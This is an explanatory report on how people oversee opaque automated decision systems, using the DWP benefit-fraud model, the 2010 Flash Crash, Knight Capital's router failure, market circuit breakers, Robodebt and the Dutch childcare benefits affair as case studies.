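# Overseeing opaque automated systems: evidence from trading, public benefits, medicine, social media and AI

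## What makes an automated system hard to oversee

Automated systems are computer programs that make decisions or prepare them for people to make. They route share orders between exchanges, rank posts in a news feed, estimate which patients will fall ill and select benefit claims for fraud checks. Oversight is how people detect, judge, correct or stop what such a program does. It is hard when the system is opaque, meaning that an overseer cannot readily predict or explain its behaviour. A system may be opaque because its operator keeps it secret, because it is technically complex or because its behaviour results from many programs interacting, and all three can apply at once.

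### One benefit claim, seen from four places

People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, the main state benefit for people of working age with little or no income, wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It screens the requests with a machine-learning model. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system from December 2025, describes the model as a binary classifier, trained on the outcomes of past requests, that estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go straight to a member of staff, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines them.

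Claimants see very little of this. DWP's privacy policy says the department may use their data to detect fraud, and it names artificial intelligence as one method. Beyond that, claimants see only whether and when they are paid. The median delay for a flagged request that staff then approve is one day. Requests caught by DWP's other fraud controls wait about as long, so claimants cannot tell from a delay whether the model caused it. A refused claimant can apply again or use the ordinary appeal process, but there is no separate process for contesting the model.

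The caseworker sees the claim and any relevant information the department holds, but no risk score. To guard against human bias, DWP mixes the flagged requests with a randomly drawn control group and does not tell staff that a model sent them the file. As a result, the people who read these files every day cannot tell which of the odd referrals came from the model.

DWP has more information about the model than anyone else, including the scores, the staff decisions and the control group. From these it calculates that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. But DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) could measure only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. "Fraud" in these figures also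 means that a member of staff declined the advance, so DWP is checking the model against the judgement of its own reviewers, which may be wrong.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the regulator that protects the rights EU citizens in Britain kept after Brexit, had heard that the model might discriminate by nationality. DWP hosted IMA staff on site and showed them classified material. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), IMA said it was assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model, said it could not give the detail, and closed the case with no further action.

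DWP's own analysts had found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. This can happen even if a model has no nationality field, since it may pick up on features that foreign claimants tend to share. The IMA discussed the fairness assessment with DWP and concluded that the EU citizens it protects run no increased risk of disadvantage, but nobody outside those discussions can tell how it reached that conclusion.

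### Secrecy, complexity and interaction

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished several kinds of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. Another comes from lack of training, since most people cannot read code. She was most interested in the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. A learning program adjusts a very large number of weights until its errors are small. The result can work well without containing any step that matches a reason a person would give, so publishing the code does little to reduce this kind of opacity.

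Much of what outsiders cannot see in the Advances model is hidden because DWP chose to keep it secret. DWP withheld seventeen entries in its public record, including the model's architecture, datasets and name, under the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, accepts that DWP has to weigh openness against tipping off fraudsters. But in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, published by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the charity's Ariane Adam said that DWP had refused details despite many requests, and that without transparency nobody can evaluate whether a system works reliably, lawfully or fairly.

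Secrecy can also hide good news. The campaign group Foxglove spent three years finding out how a benefit-fraud algorithm at the same department worked, with a view to suing. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports largely reassuring answers: staff review every case, without seeing the score, and receive a random mix of high and low scorers. The group ended the case. DWP now publishes much the same facts about the Advances model, so it presumably does not think they help fraudsters much.

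Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, attribute this kind of silence to the operator's incentives. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, who cannot see how well the agent is doing the job. Here the public is the principal and government bodies are agents. Private lenders, employers and landlords are also agents for some purposes, because the law gives them duties such as not discriminating. Disclosure can bring the operator legal liability, embarrassment or a loss of discretion, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Operators will therefore tend to exaggerate the case for secrecy, even without bad intentions.

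The same gap between private and public interest affects how operators design a system. Nearly every such system relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about, and someone must decide how much effort to put into reducing each kind of error it produces. Cofone and Strandburg expect the effort to go where blame is likely. Officials worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining one for no good reason, because the public hears about the reoffending.

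The usual excuse for secrecy is that people will "game the system" once they know how it works. For disclosure to make gaming seriously worse, Cofone and Strandburg argue, four conditions have to hold together:

- the proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation;
- the disclosure concerns traits that people can change;
- changing them costs a person less than it gains;
- the change improves the score without making the person any more deserving of the decision.

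A fraudster who invents his circumstances can easily change many traits, so on this test DWP has a real case for hiding the list of features. It is harder to see how the model's name or the amount of training data would help him. Trade secrecy, the other common excuse, hardly applies here. DWP reports no third-party involvement in the model, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy has no innovation to protect when government designs its own proxies, because the public has already paid for the work.

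They also think that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, because an operator can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model without tracing how an input becomes an output. The operator can disclose what the designers set the model to optimise, what data it learned from, and how its errors vary across groups. They add that the operator chose the inscrutable model, and that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well.

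This seems right for a system like the Advances model. DWP's analysts found the disparities by counting referrals and refusals, and did not need to interpret the classifier's parameters. The argument is weaker when an overseer wants to know what a system will do in circumstances nobody has measured, because past error rates are a guide only while the cases stay similar. Cofone and Strandburg also mean their framework to cover generative AI, such as large language models. There, advice to pick a simpler model is of little use to someone who needs a capability that only the large model has.

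Interaction can make automated systems opaque even when each one is simple and open to inspection. Suppose two shops sell the same book, and each has a one-line pricing program. Shop A trades on its reputation and sets its price at 1.2 times B's. Shop B wants to be slightly cheaper and sets its price at 0.99 times A's. Both rules are sensible, but every full round multiplies the price by 1.2 × 0.99 = 1.188, and after ten rounds a £20 book costs about £112. An auditor who read each program separately would find nothing wrong, because the problem comes from how the two interact, and nobody is responsible for that interaction.

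### Detecting, attributing, correcting, stopping

Oversight involves four tasks, and opacity hinders each differently. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) contains the nearest published scheme, which describes accountability as a chain. A forum, such as a regulator or an electorate, asks the party responsible for a system to explain it. The two discuss the answer, the forum passes judgement and imposes a sanction, and the operator changes the system. Kun insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. The chain starts with the forum's question, though, and nobody can ask a useful one until someone notices that something is wrong.

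Detecting a problem usually requires comparing many cases. A refused claimant has only their own case to go on, but DWP had a year of scores and could see that the model made more referrals for some age groups than for claimants aged 35 to 44, and that a smaller share of those referrals were correct. Secrecy does the most damage to detection because it leaves the operator as the only one able to make these comparisons.

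Finding the cause of the problem is harder, and complexity and interaction matter more here. The model may have learned from past decisions that were themselves skewed. Reviewers may treat some groups more strictly than others. DWP also suggests that fraudsters may misstate their circumstances in ways that make their requests look like honest requests from a particular group. Its published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

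An operator can try to correct a system before it has fully established what caused the problem. DWP said in July 2025 that it would retrain the model and repeat the measurements, and in a case like this only the new measurements can show whether the correction worked. Correction also involves individual cases, because retraining the model does not help someone who has already gone without an advance.

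Stopping a system requires authority and an alternative. Before DWP had the model and its other data-driven controls, it made every claimant attend an appointment in person, but it regards checking everyone as inefficient. DWP itself judged that continuing to use the model was "reasonable and proportionate". It is debatable how much DWP would lose by stopping. It told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected on review, although it credits its controls as a whole with indirectly preventing far more fraud.

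A system can sometimes be stopped before anyone can explain its behaviour. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. One set at £40, for example, would halt the two bookshops even if nobody had worked out why the price was climbing.

### Audits, monitoring and access

An audit is a limited examination that compares a system's behaviour, or the way its operator manages it, with a stated standard. DWP's fairness assessment is an example. Its analysts divided the rate at which the model flagged each group by the rate for a comparison group, and called the disparity "notable" if the ratio fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. For example, if the model flagged 7% of one group and 5% of the comparison group, the ratio would be 1.4 and the disparity notable.

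*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional classification of audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the operator examines its own system, as DWP did. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or someone the partner hires examines it. For example, a city that buys face-recognition software might test it for bias under the purchase contract. In a third-party audit, a body meant to be independent of both examines the system, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it goes on the market.

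People use the term "third-party audit" loosely. Some apply it to a consultancy's report even when the company under examination chose and paid the consultants. Raji and colleagues advise looking at the actual arrangements, since whoever selects and pays the auditor can affect the result. By convention, "audit" also excludes work by journalists and academics, who have exposed some of the worst failures. The IMA's visit to DWP is a borderline case, because the IMA came from outside but published no standard against which it judged the model. "Regulatory inspection", the term used in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems*, perhaps fits better. The institute points out that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm and have gaps in both their legal powers and their skills.

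Monitoring means continually measuring a system while it is in use. UKAuthority reported that DWP was running a fairness analysis every week after some evidence of bias towards older claimants. An audit can examine a system in more depth than a weekly statistic can, but DWP retrains its model from time to time, so an audit of last year's version may not hold for this year's.

What an auditor or monitor can find depends partly on their access to the system. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, while with white-box access they can inspect its internal workings, such as its code, its parameters (the numbers set in training) or, in a neural network, the activations that a given input produces. Kun describes a similar range of audit designs, from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with the system.

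A tester with black-box access to the Advances model could submit two invented requests that differed only in the applicant's age and compare the probabilities. Claimants have less access than this, because they learn only what a member of staff decided afterwards. A tester with white-box access could look up which features the model uses and work out how they affect the score. Neither kind of access includes training data or design records, which an operator can share or withhold separately. Researchers can measure how much more an auditor finds with deeper access.

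Evidence on how well oversight works comes from several kinds of study, which answer different questions. Investigators who reconstruct a failure from time-stamped records can establish the order of events, and sometimes which program set off the rest. Public inquiries take testimony and read internal papers, so they are better at finding out who knew of a fault and why nobody acted. Simulations can show whether programs with known rules could together produce a bad outcome, though not whether real programs did. Testers who send artificial users into a live system, or collect data from volunteers, find out how it treats people who differ in some known respect. To learn how often a system's predictions are wrong, and for whom, researchers compare them with what happened later. Randomised experiments, which give some users one version of a system and some another, isolate the system's own effect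 on people's behaviour. Incident reports and continuous monitoring can show how often failures occur in use, provided somebody also counts the miles driven or patients treated without a failure. To test human review, which DWP calls its "ultimate safeguard", researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Some researchers also study audits themselves, to see whether auditors report the faults they see and whether their reporting depends on who pays them.

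## Reconstructing trading failures from market records

Exchanges keep unusually good records of what automated systems do. For every trade, they store the price, quantity, time and accounts on both sides, so investigators can reconstruct a failure second by second. How much these records explain depends on the failure. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of trading accounts, and people still disagree about its cause. There is little dispute that old code on its own servers caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

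### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell very fast and had mostly recovered half an hour later. Two federal regulators oversee American futures and share markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. Their staffs spent nearly five months on a joint reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

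Their account starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect a portfolio against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day of unusually volatile prices and thinning demand, a mutual fund company started using a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale lasted.

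Trading volume can rise without any new lasting buyers, because a contract adds to the volume every time it changes hands. Tying sales to volume is therefore less cautious than it looks, though heavy trading usually does mean that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If fast traders buy those 900 and resell them among themselves four times, they add 3,600 contracts to the volume without bringing in a lasting buyer, and the program sells 324 more in the following minute than it otherwise would.

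CFTC and SEC staff found this kind of feedback in the trading on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long, were among the first to buy what the fund was selling. They soon began selling too, and rapidly traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume that the fund's program was following. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the share market.

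By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level, would move the price too far. For the E-mini, that meant more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and then began to climb. Such pauses were fairly routine. The exchange's parent company counted 77 of them across its futures markets in 2010.

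Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60% from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

### Disagreement about the cause

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the official findings the day after they came out. It said the fund's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running (CME Group, 2010). The fund made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. It accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell most steeply. CME Group also described the order as a legitimate hedge, placed in small pieces by a method designed to adapt to market conditions.

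CME Group's figures are compatible with the official ones, although it had an obvious interest in showing that its market had "functioned properly". If the program had sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, it still had more than half left to sell. Its small share of sales in the last minutes is also roughly what its rule would produce. When volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. The two sides disagreed about whether a seller with a small share of all trades could have caused the fall, and that depends on how many of the other trades were resales.

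Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues could examine this in *The Flash Crash* because they had records for all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May. The data did not identify high-frequency traders, so they sorted accounts by behaviour. They first identified intermediaries, which buy and sell all day and hold little. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, finish those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and keep its holdings close to that final level from minute to minute. They classed the sixteen busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

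The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb a sale of this size. While prices fell, investors who were reducing their positions for the day sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were building positions bought, which is close to the 35,000 that the fund's program sold in the same minutes. This supports the official view that the fund's order mattered a great deal, even if its share of all trades was small. It does not prove it, because others might have traded differently if the fund had stayed out.

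To test whether the intermediaries behaved differently during the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues first estimated how each group's holdings moved with prices on the three days before it:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σβ(i)Δp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the group's net holding at second t, Δ is the change since the previous second, and p is the price, measured in the smallest steps the exchange allows. The sum covers the current second and the twenty before it, and ε is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient δ shows how strongly a group sheds a position it already holds, and the β coefficients show how its buying varies with recent price changes. The researchers then checked whether these coefficients differed on 6 May.

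The coefficients changed for market makers. For high-frequency traders, only one changed detectably while prices fell. Several more changed during the recovery, but a joint test found little evidence that the overall pattern had shifted. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so a modest change could have gone undetected. The paper draws no causal conclusions, because holdings and prices affect each other.

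People sometimes take this finding as an acquittal of the fast traders, and I would be wrong to leave it at that.

Traders who behave as usual can still do harm when market conditions change. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the sales that took up a waiting buyer's offer, but about 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped a step. Their programs were good at selling just ahead of a fall. Usually other traders then buy, but on 6 May hardly any buyers remained when high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and the price continued to fall sharply. A regulator watching these accounts for unusual behaviour would have had little to notice.

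The official account and this study are also less independent of each other than they look. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and CFTC and SEC staff based part of their narrative on an early version of the paper. Outside researchers have disagreed even about basic facts that detailed records can settle, such as whether the fund submitted orders for immediate execution. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the market data firm Nanex argued it never did, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's own trading, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price.

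A further explanation emerged almost five years after the crash. In February 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from Hounslow in west London, and British police arrested him that April. The charges included spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A large spoof sell order makes it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted using an automated trading program from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014.

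In a settlement with the futures regulator, the CFTC, Sarao also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least twelve days. The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* lists 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, as one of them, but his admission does not establish how much of the fall he caused. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), which reported his sentence of a year's home detention, said only that his trades "may have contributed".

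The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have exposed him as a spoofer, because they covered only completed trades, and a spoofer does most of the damage with orders that never become trades. Even a record of every account and every transaction can therefore leave out the most important conduct.

Together, the investigators established the order of events, the size of the fund's sales and how little the intermediaries could hold. They could not establish what would have happened without any one of the fund, Sarao or the high-frequency traders, because no record contains the trades people would have made in a different market. Each of the three may have been necessary for a crash of that size, in which case the crash had no single cause.

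### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The function, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the customer's order was complete if anything switched it on.

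In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

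At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

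Senior staff saw something was wrong almost at once, because the firm's position monitor, PMON, showed large holdings building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but PMON did not display limits, raised no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the software that sent orders, so it could not stop them. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large holdings came from.

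Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no instructions telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. It did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build them.

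Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. Its explanation of how the failure happened is still specific enough to be convincing. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and it probably would have. The failure was much easier to investigate than the Flash Crash because the fault lay in a single firm's software and investigators could read the code.

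### Limits on orders before they reach the market

A rule meant to prevent this sort of accident was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

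Knight had carried out its reviews, but its compliance department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Several controls checked orders before they entered the router, but Knight did too little to check the orders that came out. Comparing the two would have revealed the fault. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and nobody noticed that the rule required him to certify something different.

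Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise, generated false quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for guarding only against an exact repetition. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant, at its own expense, to review its controls. The SEC's staff could object to Knight's choice of consultant.

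Ten years later, Citigroup had working limits, but they were too loose. On 2 May 2022, one of its London traders meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. They found that a pop-up window had listed 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18 lines, and that the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Like Knight's emails, the warnings had no effect, whereas the hard limit stopped more than half of the order without anyone having to read a warning.

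### Pausing a market

An exchange can also step in when a firm's own controls fail. In the summer of 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share whose price had moved more than 10% in five minutes. The trial began with the companies in the S&P 500. Officials at a CFTC advisory meeting that November described it as covering the thousand largest companies and several hundred exchange-traded funds. A trigger like this can miss an error that moves prices more slowly. Knight's trades moved some prices by more than 10%, but over as long as 45 minutes.

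Price bands later replaced these pauses. Under rules that took effect in 2013, exchanges refuse trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% for a large company. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Unlike a plain pause, the bands prevent absurd trades like those of 6 May 2010, some of which were at a penny.

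Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all American shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach.

CME Group credits the five-second pause with the recovery on 6 May, saying it gave traders time to enter new orders. The timing fits this explanation well. But the pause affected only futures, and many shares kept falling, so a halt in one market may do little for prices in another. For a similar reason, CME Group urged regulators to adopt uniform price limits and pauses for shares and share-based futures.

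The prospect of a trading halt may also deepen a fall in prices, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can, and their selling brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On its first day, the market hit the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. The same happened three days later, and the authorities suspended the rule.

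The American breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but they were reviewing their own rule. China's thresholds were much closer together, which gave sellers more reason to hurry and may explain the difference. Nobody can estimate the size of the effect with much confidence, because there are so few halts to compare and bad news arrived on the same days.

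The European Union also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. This is useful when a faulty program has left many orders waiting on an exchange. It would have been less useful to Knight, because Knight's orders quickly became trades and its servers kept sending new ones. Knight needed someone with the authority to cut the router's connection to the market.

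### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Kirilenko and colleagues could obtain every account's trades from a single source because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, but American shares trade on many venues. In July 2012, two weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build a common database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database tracks orders for shares across all markets from the moment a customer places them, including any cancellations (SEC, 2026). Investigators can therefore use it to look for spoofing, which they cannot do with a list of completed trades.

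The Consolidated Audit Trail has been slow and expensive to build. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan only in November 2016. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the SEC approved cost-saving measures that September. One of them loosened the requirement to link the stages of each order by the following day, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*.

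The database has since become smaller and now holds less personal information. In January 2026 the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended the requirement that brokers report customers' names, addresses, years of birth and tax numbers. This reduces the damage a data theft could do, but an investigator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to get the trader's name from somewhere else, presumably the broker. In March the SEC approved a new funding model and allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old. The SEC estimates the main savings at $50 million to $70 million a year, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

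Three years is short compared with the Sarao case, in which prosecutors brought charges nearly five years after the crash for conduct that had begun more than a year before it. The audit trail would not have held his orders anyway, because it covers shares and options on them, while he and the mutual fund were trading futures.

The argument over costs continued in August 2026, when the exchanges asked for an exemption related to recovering some of what they had spent on the project's last stage. On 1 September, the SEC's *Notice of Request for Exemption Related to Period 4* (2026) invited public comment.

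## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

Trading records seldom show why the people in charge of a faulty program kept it running, but a public inquiry can question them under oath and order departments to hand over documents. In 2022 and 2023, Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The British inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, has heard 298 witnesses, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. A Dutch parliamentary committee had far less time to investigate the childcare benefits affair. Parliament set up the committee in July 2020 and wanted its findings by Christmas.

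In each case a public body demanded money from people who often did not owe it, and kept doing so for years after the first warnings. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning. Horizon was accounting software, and the central step in Robodebt was a division that anyone could have checked with a calculator.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each fortnight's payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has a coarser figure, the total an employer paid over a period, often the whole year. For years the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the two and had staff investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. Staff read the file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, asked the employer.

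In 2015 the government approved a plan to pursue about 867,000 possible overpayments from three past years using as little staff time as possible. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, explains how it worked in an overview included in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). DHS told recipients to go online to explain a mismatch. If they did not reply, could not explain it or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period. Where the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, DHS raised a debt.

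Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the year's income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the full benefit is, in round figures, A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, a person earning A$1,000 is entitled to 600 − 0.5 × 800 = A$200. The claimant owes nothing, but the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,200 in all, and a 10% penalty of the kind DHS charged brings the demand to A$5,720.

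People who need benefits often have uneven earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the expert who advised the commission on averaging singles out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

Few recipients could have caught the mistake. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% responded to DHS's letters, many of which presumably went to old addresses. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some of those who logged on confirmed the employer's correct total without being warned that DHS would spread it over weeks when they had not worked. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

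The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had probably been overpaid at some point, but nobody knows how many because DHS never did the work needed to find out.

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and claimed that no new legislation was necessary. In September 2016 DHS expanded the scheme from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Holmes thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but it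 ran for almost three more years.

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, stopped it by going to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers told DHS that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. DHS recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view of averaging in general. The government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration against the method, and on 19 November 2019 the minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

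### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits with fake addresses, ministers demanded tougher checks. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the administration began using a model trained on correct and incorrect applications to select suspect ones. The model used several dozen indicators, and staff manually checked the applications it selected.

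One of the indicators was Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that its use had been improper and discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality.

The model did only part of the damage in the affair, although people often describe it as an algorithm scandal. The model selected whose papers staff would examine more closely. When staff found something wrong, the treatment that followed ruined families, and much of it resulted from rules that officials had chosen themselves.

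Under the "all or nothing" approach, a family could lose the whole year's childcare allowance because of a missing signature or because the parents had not paid all of their own contribution. For example, a family that received €9,000 but paid only €800 of its required €1,000 contribution could have to repay the full €9,000, which it had already spent on childcare. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution, €200 in this example. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which set the policy, did not want a change, so the tax administration continued to reclaim the full allowance.

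The administration also stopped the allowances of entire groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider, sometimes without warning and before looking at anyone's file. Senior officials described a dilemma in which 80% of such parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but the committee found no figures to support that ratio. Officials refused a personal repayment plan to parents they thought had acted with malice or gross negligence. A common reason for that judgement was that the parent had reported late that childcare had ended. Parents who were refused a plan had to repay in 24 equal instalments or risk losing a car or a home.

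The administration had a financial reason to keep going. It received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. An office with such a target has little incentive to check whether the errors it finds are real.

Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that hundreds of children had to leave the family home.

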